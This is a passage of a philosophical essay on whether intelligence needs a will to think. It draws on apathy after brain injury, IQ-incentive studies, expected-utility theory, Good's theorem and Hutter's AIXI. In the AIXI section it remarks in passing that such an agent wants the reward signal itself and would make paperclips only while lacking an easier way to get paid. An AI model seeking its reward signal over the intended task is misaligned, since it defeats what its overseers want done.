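He did fail one test badly, the Wisconsin card sorting test. The cards differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and the person has to work out the sorting rule from being told whether each choice is right or wrong. The professor had not found the first rule after 50 cards, although someone who tried colour, then shape, then number would normally find it within a few.

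This failure could support Land's view. Unlike a memory test, which tells people exactly what to do, the card test requires them to come up with their own guesses. Perhaps a mind without drive stops producing guesses, in which case the professor had lost part of his intelligence along with his motivation. But the strokes may have damaged his intelligence and his motivation separately. Levy and Dubois (2006), in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, treat difficulty in working out a plan of action as a separate problem from the failure to start thinking, and link the planning difficulty to damage in several brain areas, including part of the caudate nucleus.

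Evidence from other patients supports the second explanation. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, people who lose the ability to activate their own minds often also have trouble with planning and control, but some have no cognitive problems. If losing drive always meant losing intelligence, there would be no such people. But in *Obsessive compulsive behavioural changes bilateral basal ganglia lesions*, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues scanned seven patients whose intellect seemed preserved and found reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which people use for planning. Ordinary tests may have missed some loss of ability in these patients.

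### Does a question make someone want to think?

These patients have almost no drive and, by their own account, almost no thoughts, which seems to support the starting claim. Whether it does depends on why they answer when someone asks them a question. The professor may answer because he still feels that he ought to, which would be a motive, though a joyless one, and so consistent with the claim. Or the question may trigger the thought directly, just as "What is the capital of France?" brings Paris to mind even in someone who would rather think about something else. In that case he thinks without wanting to, and the claim is false as stated.

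Healthy people have plenty of thoughts they don't want. Someone lying awake over an unpaid bill often badly wants to stop thinking about it. Even among the patients with empty minds, Laplane's group found one who felt an "absolute necessity" to count until reaching a multiple of nine.

The starting claim is more plausible if it covers only sustained, deliberate thinking. A person can answer a question in a second or two, but writing a proof or planning a journey takes many steps, and something has to keep the person going from one to the next. The doctors who treated the Corsican woman noticed that their patients tended to stop what they were doing unless someone kept prompting them. Habib adds that prompting sometimes fails. A patient who needs prompting every few minutes could answer many questions without ever doing a piece of research.

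The motivation to think need not come from a love of thinking. Ana, the clerk, took up mathematics for a better salary, and a teacher's questions or fear of failing can also keep a student working.

Brain injuries also show that a person can lose one part of volition and keep others. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, some patients know what they want to do and talk readily about their plans, but lack the drive to begin. Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare the difficulty of starting a thought with the freezing that affects some people with Parkinson's disease, who suddenly cannot take the next step when walking. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, seemed to have lost his desires as well. He did not ask for food even after more than 24 hours without it, and ate dishes he used to dislike with the same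 apparent satisfaction as his old favourites.

Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, proposed that the deficit is in the process that turns an expected reward into activity. If they are right, a patient could see that a reward is worth having and still not act. This complicates Land's picture, because "wanting to think" could mean either preferring to think or having the push that starts the thinking. Human beings apparently need that separate push, but an agent built to calculate the best action and then carry it out would not.

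A patient known as EVR had a different problem. After surgeons removed the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes on both sides of his brain, his behaviour changed profoundly, and for the next eight years he could not meet his responsibilities at work or at home. Yet his measured intelligence was superior, and people thought he was malingering and could do better if he chose.

Unlike the professor, whose mind was blank, EVR could reason well about the problems that examiners gave him, but he still could not run his own life. In a test, the examiner chooses the problem, decides when it is finished and provides a reason to work on it. Outside the clinic, EVR had to do all of that himself. If intelligence includes skill at finding which actions achieve a goal, a high test score may not reflect all of it. This matters when psychologists use IQ tests to measure how motivation affects intelligence.

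### Paying people to do better on IQ tests

If people think better when they have more reason to, paying them for good answers should raise their scores. For more than a decade, the main evidence that it does was *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier experiments. It combined 46 samples with 2,008 participants, and in each experiment researchers had randomly chosen who would be offered a reward. The average gain was 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. It was 0.94 standard deviations (about 14 points) in samples with below-average IQs and 0.26 (about 4 points) in the others.

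That result has largely collapsed. Some of the most impressive data came from a 1978 article co-written by the psychologist Stephen Breuning, which reported that record albums, portable radios and tickets to sporting events raised IQ scores. A government investigation had found in 1987 that Breuning fabricated results in other research. After the psychologist Russell Warne raised concerns about the 1978 article, the journal retracted it. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), Duckworth and her colleagues then repeated their analysis without it and retracted their own paper in May 2025.

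*The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (Warne, 2025) gives the new figures from the retraction notice. Removing Breuning's data lowers the average gain from 9.6 IQ points to 7.1. The remaining studies also show strong signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. Correcting for this lowers the gain to about 2.4 points, with enough uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. Breuning's participants were high-school students in special education classes, so the large gain for people with low scores is now doubtful too. Warne was writing on the website of a company that sells an IQ test and has an interest in the effect being small, but the estimates come from the researchers who originally reported the large effect.

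Newer experiments also suggest a small effect. In three experiments published in 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac offered cash rewards and found a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. The gain was not statistically significant in any single experiment, and larger rewards did not produce larger gains. In *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, 99 adults took a set of intelligence tests both with and without the prospect of payment. They reported trying harder for money, but their scores did not rise significantly.

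Such studies are hard to interpret because people judge their own effort partly by how well they think they did. Someone who finds a test easy may conclude that she concentrated hard. Bates (2025), in *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, therefore asked people about their effort both before and after the test. In a sample of 393 adults, scores on a short reasoning test had a correlation of 0.24 with effort reported afterwards, but almost none (0.03) with the effort people had said beforehand that they would make.

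Bates then used money to change how hard people tried. He gave 500 adults a test in which they had to imagine folding paper, and offered a randomly chosen half of them £2 if they got at least one more item right on a second version. Because he could not randomly assign effort itself, he used the reward to estimate its effect. If the reward affects scores only by making people try harder, dividing its effect on scores by its effect on effort gives the effect of effort on scores. For example, if a reward raised effort by 0.2 units and scores by 0.1, one unit of effort would raise scores by 0.5.

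The £2 offer raised effort, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was close to zero. Bates repeated the experiment with 1,237 people and a different questionnaire about effort, and the estimate was larger, at 0.27 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.62). On the usual IQ scale, trying one standard deviation harder might therefore lower a person's score by as much as 1 point or raise it by as much as 9, with a gain of 4 as the best estimate. Bates says his results rule out the idea that effort improves intelligence. The second experiment is too imprecise to rule it out, although neither experiment gives much support to the old figure of a 10-point gain just from offering a reward.

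Rewards may matter more when a test also measures confidence. In *Gender, confidence, and the mismeasure of intelligence, competitiveness, and literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) argue that an intelligence test should measure how confident people are in each answer and pay them to report their confidence truthfully. They found that both changes affect measured intelligence, particularly for women. A person who is right but unsure may be reluctant to act on her answer, so confidence matters for skill at achieving goals even if it doesn't affect her ability to fold paper in her head.

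None of these experiments compares people who want to think with people who don't want to think at all. Bates's volunteers were paid to take part, so even those who weren't offered the bonus had a reason to try. If an extra £2 didn't improve their scores, it doesn't follow that they would have done as well with no motive. As Warne points out, a bored person who answers at random to get out of the room will do very badly. The experiments suggest that once people are trying reasonably hard, wanting to do better adds little to their performance over the next few minutes. This is compatible with the starting claim, which is only that thinking requires some motive.

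### What motivation can do in years

Bostrom might like the general conclusion Bates draws from his results. Bates suggests that voluntary effort can direct a person's mental abilities towards a chosen problem but cannot fundamentally change how well those abilities work, just as someone can choose where to look but cannot sharpen her eyesight by trying.

Even if that is right for a three-minute test, it leaves out what people can do by applying their abilities to the same thing for years. Someone who reads for half an hour every evening will have read for more than 1,800 hours after ten years, about a year of full-time work. She may be no quicker at imagining folded paper, but she will know far more and be better at solving problems in the subjects she has studied. Bates himself recommends that schools use spaced practice and systematic time on task instead of merely urging pupils to try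 harder. Both require pupils to keep coming back to the work, so they depend on motivation in a way that a short test does not.

Thinking hard can also be unpleasant enough to make people stop. Bates cites his earlier research suggesting that conscientious people, who tend to be organised and persistent, find effort less frustrating and so are less likely to give up. If so, a person may study for years because she tolerates the work well, not because she loves it. The success of Ben, the analyst who passed every exam for the money without coming to enjoy mathematics, would then be fairly ordinary.

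In the other half of the retracted paper by Duckworth and her colleagues, observers watched 15 minutes of video of each of 251 adolescent boys taking an IQ test and rated how hard he was trying. Boys rated as trying harder had higher IQ scores, did better at school and stayed in education longer. In early adulthood, they were more likely to have jobs and had fewer criminal convictions. Duckworth and her colleagues withdrew the whole paper, but said that this half needed no correction.

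The researchers separated the effect of intelligence from that of whatever traits made the boys try hard. Intelligence accounted for 31% of the differences in school performance and the other traits for about 9%. For years of education the figures were 11% and 5%, and for employment they were under 2% and 8%. So these traits mattered a good deal in the long run, even though paying people to try harder during a test makes little difference to their scores. But the study was observational, and the same family or school might have encouraged both effort and success.

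It is also unclear what the boys wanted. A boy who works hard on a test that has no consequences for him may be curious about the puzzles, but he may also be competitive or compliant with authority, as Duckworth and her colleagues mention. These motives would have looked much the same on video. The results therefore support the idea that lasting motivation helps people develop and use their abilities, but not the growth claim, which says that the motivation has to be a love of learning.

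Curiosity has an advantage over most other motives because it works when nobody is paying or watching. A student who wants only to pass an exam can stop at the end of the syllabus, while a curious one may read on and learn something useful twenty years later that no teacher could have known to assign. This is presumably part of why some researchers have built curiosity into learning machines. But a far-sighted student who cared only about her career could also see that wide reading tends to be useful, and read just as much. Curiosity's advantage is greatest for people who can't foresee what they will need to know, which includes nearly everyone.

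People like Ben can't fully settle the matter, because they too were curious as babies. Babies stare at new things, put them in their mouths and drop them to see what happens, long before anyone could motivate them with pay or exams. Even an adult who thinks only for money has a mind that curiosity helped to build. Refuting the growth claim would require finding a person who became highly intelligent without ever having been curious. Such a person may not exist, and if none does, the reason might be how human brains develop rather than what intelligence requires.

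Taylor conceded that Land's claim seems true of humans and over short timescales. The brain-damaged patients support this even over a few hours, since without drive or a prompt a person may not think from one hour to the next. The IQ experiments limit it, because over a few minutes a stronger wish to do well barely improves the thinking of people who are already trying. The evidence about years still concerns a short timescale in her sense, since no human gets nearly as much thinking done in a lifetime as her ideal optimiser.

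The professor resembles such an optimiser in one respect. He had done most of his learning before the strokes, and for at least seven years afterwards he kept a powerful intellect that he had no desire to use. But he built that intellect when he was still getting out of bed at three in the morning to work, and he probably would not have become a professor if he had had the same strokes at twenty.

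## An ideal agent that keeps facts and values apart

Human cases can't show whether a mind could think well without ever having valued thought, because everyone who thinks for a living was curious as a child. Taylor's reply to Land relies instead on a hypothetical agent, an expected-utility maximiser that keeps its beliefs separate from its wants. Whether this agent is a counterexample to Land depends on how it works, and especially on why it would think at all.

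### Building the agent

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences between gambles. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance of 50 paperclips and a 70% chance of none. They assumed that the preferences obey four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
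- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y when the other 90% is the same in both gambles.

An agent that obeys all four must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, as abramdemski explains in *VNM Theorem*, an article on LessWrong. One can find the function by offering the agent gambles. Suppose no paperclips has a utility of 0 and 100 paperclips has a utility of 1. If the agent considers 40 paperclips for certain just as good as a 0.4 chance of 100 and otherwise none, then 40 paperclips have a utility of 0.4, as they would if the agent valued every paperclip equally. An agent that needs a 0.7 chance cares more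 about the first few paperclips than about later ones. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size of a temperature scale, but the agent's preferences determine the rest of the function.

The axioms require consistent preferences but leave the content of the function open. An agent can obey all four while wanting as many paperclips as possible, as few as possible, or to understand number theory and nothing else. An agent that preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would be inconsistent, and might pay a little for each swap until it had what it started with and less money.

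Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the probabilities in a gamble as objective chances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Outside a casino, an agent rarely knows these chances and has to rely on its own degrees of belief. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for this case, summarised in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024). Savage considered acts whose outcome depends on an unknown state of the world, such as taking a walk when it may rain. If an agent's preferences between enough such acts are coherent, it chooses as if it had both probabilities and a utility function.

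Both theorems describe an agent at a single moment. To describe how it learns, one has to add a rule, and the standard one is Bayesian updating. When the agent learns some evidence e, its new probability for a hypothesis h becomes

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Suppose the agent must choose between two designs for a machine. Design A will make 100 paperclips if the wire in the warehouse is soft and none if it is stiff, and the reverse is true of Design B. The agent is 60% confident that the wire is soft, and it has a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the test indicates soft wire, the agent's confidence rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. If the test indicates stiff wire, its confidence in soft wire falls to 0.12/0.44, or about 27%.

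The formula's inputs and output are all probabilities. After a result of "stiff", the agent switches its preference from design A to design B, but it wanted A only for the sake of paperclips and wants B for the same reason. Learning constantly changes this agent's instrumental values, but its final value stays the same because the agent has no rule for changing it.

### Why it studies

If the agent must choose a design when it is 60% sure that the wire is soft, it picks design A and expects 60 paperclips. If it could first find out whether the wire is soft, it would pick the right design and get 100, so finding out is worth 40 paperclips. Once it is 99% sure, it expects 99 paperclips from design A, and finding out is worth only 1 more.

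The 80% test loses its value sooner. At the start it is worth 20 paperclips, because an agent that follows it will choose correctly 80% of the time instead of 60%. An agent that is 99% sure the wire is soft has no use for the test, because even a result of "stiff" would leave it 96% sure, and it would still choose design A.

| Confidence that the wire is soft | Expected paperclips if it decides now | Value of a certain answer | Value of the 80% test |
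|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 0 |

So the agent studies hard at first and later has almost no reason to continue, which is how Taylor expects an ideal optimiser to behave. How soon it stops depends on how much it could lose by being wrong. A 1% risk of choosing the wrong design means an expected loss of one paperclip if the machine will make 100, but 10 billion if it will make a trillion. A paperclip maximiser that planned to use up the solar system might study wire for a very long time.

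The calculation assigned no value to thought itself, since the 40 paperclips are just the difference between 100 and 60. Suppose a curious agent also wants paperclips, but counts each new fact it learns as worth two of them. When both agents are 99% sure about the wire, someone offers them a conclusive test in exchange for two paperclips. The ordinary agent declines, since it would give up two paperclips to gain one. The curious agent accepts, because the fact alone is worth two. It would also give up a paperclip to learn the number of grains of sand on a beach, which the ordinary agent would do only if a decision about paperclips depended on it.

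The starting claim is true of both agents in the sense that each studies because it prefers studying to the alternative, but only the curious one values what it learns for its own sake.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, asks why knowing something is better than knowing nothing. He allows that knowledge may be an end in itself, but he is interested in an answer that doesn't depend on this. The British statistician I. J. Good gave such an answer in 1967, when he proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the agent's decision.

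Torsell explains that Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined someone thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given many further facts. On the theory Ayer was criticising, both numbers are correct relative to their evidence, so he asked why anyone should prefer to bet by the number based on more evidence. Good replied that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do better. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof of this in the 1920s, which he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

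The proof is short. Suppose an experiment could have various results, and write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of action a once the agent has learned result e. The agent can then expect:

Deciding first: max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ]

Learning first: Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ]

An agent that decides before learning a result has to pick one action for all possible results. An agent that learns the result first can pick the best action for each one. It could still pick the same action every time, so it can't expect to do worse. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. Suppose a government wants to maximize total after-tax income. If it can choose the best tax system for Alabama and the best one for Wyoming, it will do at least as well as if it had to impose a single system on the whole country.

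### What the proof assumes

The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as it stands. The proof is valid, but it relies on several assumptions, and when any of them fails, an agent may have good reason to stay ignorant.

The information has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it requires no money or time and no missed opportunities. The experiment also must not interfere with whatever the agent is deciding about. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it beforehand to make sure it's dry.

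The agent must also expect to use the information well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. That prisoner should refuse to look at the result, and so should a compulsive loser who learns correctly from evidence but then always picks the worst option.

Good's theorem also depends on how the agent calculates expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, a tester has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would also take a second, transparent box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good the news of it would be, so they take only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that it holds the million. If the tester offers a free look inside the closed box first,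 a player who looks will then take both boxes whatever he sees, so looking is a sign that the closed box is empty. Skyrms points out that an evidential decision theorist will therefore refuse to look. The theorem holds in Savage's theory, in which the agent judges an act by what it brings about in each possible state of the world.

Ahmed and Salow add a case that involves no trickery. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can narrow the direction down to three neighbouring numbers, but she can't tell which three. If the hand is at 53, her evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54. For 60 cents she can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the number is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. Without looking she would buy neither, since each is worth 50 cents to her. But if she glances when the hand is at 53, two of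 the three numbers are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. If the number is even, she bets on odd and also loses. She can work this out beforehand, so she should refuse to look. Good's proof assumes that evidence can't be like this, but philosophers disagree about whether it can, as Ahmed and Salow admit.

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves proved the same result for agents whose evidence is uncertain. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, at least on plausible theories of how such agents should decide. An agent has imprecise beliefs if, for example, it can say only that the chance of soft wire is between 40% and 70%.

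Skyrms implicitly assumes that the agent's utilities are the same before and after the experiment, so the agent wants the same things when it acts on the information as when it decided to gather it. Of the proof's assumptions, this one matters most for Land. If studying might change what the agent wants, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent has to weigh the benefit of studying against the risk to its values, as Gandhi did with Land's pill.

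Good's theorem shows that if learning doesn't change an agent's values, the agent has a reason to learn things that bear on its decisions, whatever its utility function. The theorem can't be evidence that learning leaves values unchanged, because that is one of its assumptions.

### Thinking at a price

So far the agent has learned by testing wire, but Land was writing about thought. In the strictest version of the theory, coherent probabilities must give every logical truth a probability of 1, so the ideal agent already knows every theorem of mathematics and every consequence of its own beliefs. It can still learn by observing the world, but further thought would teach it nothing. Taylor's remark that such optimisers "already think a lot" therefore understates the point, if anything.

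Skyrms extends Good's result to agents that lack this ability and can learn just by thinking. The agent mainly has to regard its future thinking as a way of learning. Suppose it is 60% sure that a design will work and is about to spend an hour on calculations. It may expect a 60% chance of becoming certain that the design works and a 40% chance of becoming certain that it doesn't. Its future confidence then averages 60%, which matches its current confidence. If it expected to be 80% confident on average after the hour, then either it would be expecting something more like advertising than learning, or it should already be 80% confident.

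For any real agent, thinking also takes time and energy. In an example from an essay on the website Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald accounted for this in 1991 by defining the value of a computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains it as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The agent stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value.

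Suppose a calculation would settle the question about the wire but lose the agent five paperclips. When the agent is 60% sure, the calculation is worth 40 − 5 = 35 paperclips, so it does the calculation. When it is 99% sure, the value is 1 − 5 = −4, so it builds the machine without calculating. In this framework a computation has no effect on the outside world and always counts as a loss. The agent gets nothing from thinking except a better decision, much like Ben, the analyst who took every exam for the money, but it still thinks whenever the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the loss.

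*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that finding the best possible sequence of computations is intractable, so some programs consider only the immediate benefit of the next one. This often works better than not weighing computations at all, but it can make an agent stop too early. Suppose an agent was 60% sure that the wire is soft, and a test that is 80% accurate has raised its confidence to 86%. A second test seems pointless, because even a result of "stiff" would only bring its confidence back to 60%, and it would still choose design A. But if two further tests both indicated stiff wire, the agent would switch to design B, and that possibility makes the pair worth nearly six paperclips. An agent has to look two tests ahead to see this, so one that looks only one test ahead will stop unless it is curious enough to run the second test anyway. Even when only paperclips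 matter, then, some curiosity can make up for not planning far enough ahead.

### Deciding whether to think

Deciding whether something is worth thinking about also takes thought. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She could first consider how to decide, such as whether to use a rule of thumb or a detailed calculation. But she could also consider how to make that choice, and so on without end. If she always had to decide whether a question was worth thinking about before thinking about it, she would never begin.

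The regress is a problem if the starting claim means that wanting to think must result from deliberation, because then nobody could want to think for the first time. At some point thinking has to start without a prior decision to start it.

Some theorists extend the series of decisions to infinity and look for a limit at which it settles. Thorstad doubts that such limits have much to do with the problems limited agents face. On his view, a person typically faces only the first few levels, because she can't deliberately respond to considerations at higher levels, and each level has its own standard of success. It may be rational for her to use a quick rule even if it sometimes produces a poor choice. He also notes research suggesting that people control their thinking largely through feelings that arise while they think, such as the sense that an answer is right, and much less by reasoning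 about their reasoning.

Russell has a solution that suits machines better. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he observes that a computer with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, and that one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, will do best in the situations its designers have in mind. The designers should aim for that program. It may well contain an instruction to start by thinking about every problem for a tenth of a second, which the machine can follow without having to decide that this is a good idea.

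An agent can also act sensibly on its beliefs and wants without examining them. Ahmed and Salow cite the ancient example of Chrysippus' dog. The dog reaches a point where its path splits into three, fails to smell its quarry on two of the paths and runs down the third. It acts rationally given what it believes, although it doesn't know that it has beliefs.

Land might welcome this solution. If an intelligent machine needs a built-in habit of thinking, then something like a will to think precedes any reasoning. The professor whose strokes left him silent until someone spoke to him seems to have lost that habit, and his ability to reason was of little use without it. Since volition includes the drive to think, Land is right that an intelligence needs some volition to do anything.

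An agent can have a habit of thinking without valuing thought for its own sake. We can tell whether it does by what it would give up to keep the habit. Suppose a paperclip maximiser always checks a design for ten minutes, and an engineer shows it that five minutes would catch the same faults. It would let her shorten the check, because it could use the other five minutes to make paperclips. An agent that valued checking for its own sake would lose something by the change and would want compensation. Similarly, a driver may check her mirror every few seconds without deciding to, yet be glad when she buys a car that does it for her.

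This works only for an agent that can consider the engineer's offer. A simpler machine will go on checking for ten minutes no matter what anyone tells it. From its behaviour, an observer could equally well describe it as a paperclip maker with a wasteful habit or as a machine that wants ten minutes of thought for its own sake and then wants paperclips.

### What choices can't reveal

A similar ambiguity affects every agent that maximises expected utility, and it leads to the best objection to Taylor's separation of fact and value. Suppose Maria is indifferent between a ticket that pays £100 if the river floods her town this winter and a ticket that pays £100 if it doesn't. Perhaps she thinks a flood is as likely as not, and the money would be worth the same to her either way. Or perhaps she thinks the probability of a flood is only 1/4, but she would need the money much more if her house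 were under water.

The two descriptions can match perfectly. Start with probabilities of 1/2 for a flood and 1/2 for no flood. Change them to 1/4 and 3/4, and at the same time multiply the utility of everything that could happen in a flood by 2, and the utility of everything that could happen without one by 2/3. The changes cancel:

Flood: 1/4 × 2 = 1/2

No flood: 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

Every action therefore has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so no choice Maria could make would show which is true.

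Watching her learn doesn't show which description is correct either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is four times as likely if a flood is coming as it is otherwise. On the first description, her probability of a flood rises from 1/2 to 4/5, while on the second it rises from 1/4 to 4/7. But once the different utilities are included, what happens in a flood counts four times as much in her decisions as what happens without one on both descriptions, so she makes the same choices.

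Savage's theorem gives Maria a unique set of probabilities only if we assume that a given prize is worth the same to her whether or not the town floods, and her choices can't confirm that assumption. If choices are the only evidence, there may seem to be no fact about how much they reflect her beliefs and how much they reflect her wants. Land could say that separating the two was only ever a way of describing her.

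How much this objection matters depends on what probabilities and utilities are. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two approaches. The first treats preferences as basic and uses probabilities and utilities only to represent them, which makes the objection hard to answer. The second treats probabilities and utilities as basic, so that the theory specifies what an agent should prefer given what it believes and wants. Maria's beliefs and wants then affect more than her choice of tickets. For example, a flood will surprise her much less if she thinks it is as likely as not than if she gives it one chance in four.

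Machines are a simpler case because an engineer can look inside them. She may find that one machine stores a probability of 0.25 for a flood in one part of its memory and uses a separate routine to work out how good each outcome is. Another machine might store 0.5 and use a different routine, but always make the same choices. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell the machines apart, even though each keeps its facts and values in different places. This ambiguity limits what people can infer from behaviour, but it doesn't show that facts and values are mixed inside the machine.

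The same point weakens an argument for orthogonality based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They proved that any coherent agent can be described as having a utility function, not that the agent contains one. A machine could store a single number for each state of the world, combining how likely the state is with how much outcomes in that state matter. No part of the machine would then be purely a belief or purely a want. Because coherence alone doesn't guarantee that the two are separate, Taylor has to stipulate that her optimiser keeps them apart.

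Even this mixed machine would give Land's argument little support. It could adjust its combined numbers as evidence came in and go on making paperclips forever. For Land to be right, thinking would have to make the machine more inclined to choose thinking for its own sake. It wouldn't gain that inclination just because observers can't separate its beliefs from its wants.

### A consistent description

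Land claimed that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is not really conceivable. The ideal agent is a fairly complete answer to that, because one can describe it without contradiction. It wants to know whatever would help it make paperclips, and it keeps thinking only as long as that leads to more of them. Land could rightly object that this description assumes the separation of facts and values that he denies, but someone who says that a thing is impossible has to show where the description of it goes wrong. His remark that advanced thinking is always "an action upon itself" doesn't show this, since the agent could rewrite its own methods and use its present utility function to judge the new ones.

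To say that anyone could build such an agent, or that one would ever arise, is a much larger step. Exact updating and exact maximisation quickly become intractable, as the essay on Edge notes, so real machines can only approximate them. The ideal agent also starts with everything it needs to learn efficiently. It could work out that a definite answer about the wire was worth 40 paperclips only because it already knew that the wire might be soft or stiff, how likely each was, and what each would mean for its two designs. An agent that has just begun to learn knows none of this, so it can't yet tell which questions matter for making paperclips, let alone what the answers are worth.

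## Learning agents with and without a reward for learning

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent, AIXI, that begins with almost no knowledge. It starts with only a preference for simple explanations of what it observes, and its only goal is reward. Hutter (2003) claims in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. If he is right, the growth claim is false, because AIXI doesn't value learning for its own sake. But later work, some of it Hutter's own, showed that AIXI can stop learning too early. The usual remedies make an agent explore more than its expected reward would justify, and this is the best mathematical evidence for Land's side.

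### An agent that wants only reward

AIXI is a reinforcement learner. At each step it takes an action, and the world returns an observation and a number, the reward. Hutter expects people to control the reward because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". This is just the arrangement Land objects to, in which an intelligence gets its values as orders from outside. (Strictly, AIXI wants the reward signal itself. If its owner paid it one unit per paperclip, it would make paperclips only as long as it had no easier way to get paid.)

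At step t of a life that lasts m steps, AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

a(t) = argmax over a(t) Σ over e(t) … max over a(m) Σ over e(m) [ r(t) + … + r(m) ] × Σ over p 2^(−length of p)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each p is a computer program that could be the world AIXI lives in. It takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs what AIXI would perceive. The sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has perceived so far and then output the future under consideration. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 13-bit program 1/8,192. If those two were the only programs that fitted the past, AIXI would be about 89% confident in the shorter one.

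The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life. Each e is a percept, which is an observation together with a reward, and each Σ over e adds up the possible percepts according to their weight. Each "max" means AIXI will pick the best action at that later step, given what it has perceived by then. "Argmax" selects the best action to take now.

AIXI learns because programs that predicted the past wrongly drop out of the sum. It will also experiment, for the same reason that the ideal paperclip maker tested its wire. The later maximisations take account of what it will know by then, so the formula needs no separate term for knowledge.

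Nobody can build AIXI, which Hutter calls uncomputable, and the running time of his computable substitute doubles with each bit added to the maximum program length. Like Taylor's optimiser, AIXI matters here because people can prove things about it.

### How it stops learning

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a simplified version of AIXI that considers far fewer possible worlds. The agent has two actions, which we can think of as levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The right lever gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the right lever never giving a reward, 1/4 to it giving rewards from the beginning, and smaller and smaller probabilities to later starting points. It also discounts later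 rewards, multiplying their value by 0.9 for each step of delay.

On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, always pulling the left lever is worth 0.5. Trying the right lever once at the start, and going back to the left one if it pays nothing, is worth more:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

So the agent explores. But suppose it tries the right lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that this lever never pays is now 102/103, and another try at any later time is worth at most

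102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never touches the right lever again. If that lever starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent won't find out, and from then on it will get half the reward it could.

A more patient agent would keep trying for longer. If it gave each reward 0.999 times the weight of the one before, another try after the failure at step 100 would eventually be worth about 0.504, and it would try again. But a failure at step 1,000 or later would also stop it from ever trying again. Patience can largely substitute for curiosity, though not completely in this example.

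The agent has made no mistake by its own standards, since it judged that a chance of 1 in 103 wasn't worth what it would have to give up. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a much worse case. AIXI's initial probabilities depend on the language the programs are written in, because a world that takes a long program in one language may take a short one in another. Leike and Hutter choose a language that makes one kind of world very probable. In that world, everything goes on as usual as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but if it ever deviates, it gets a reward of 0 forever.

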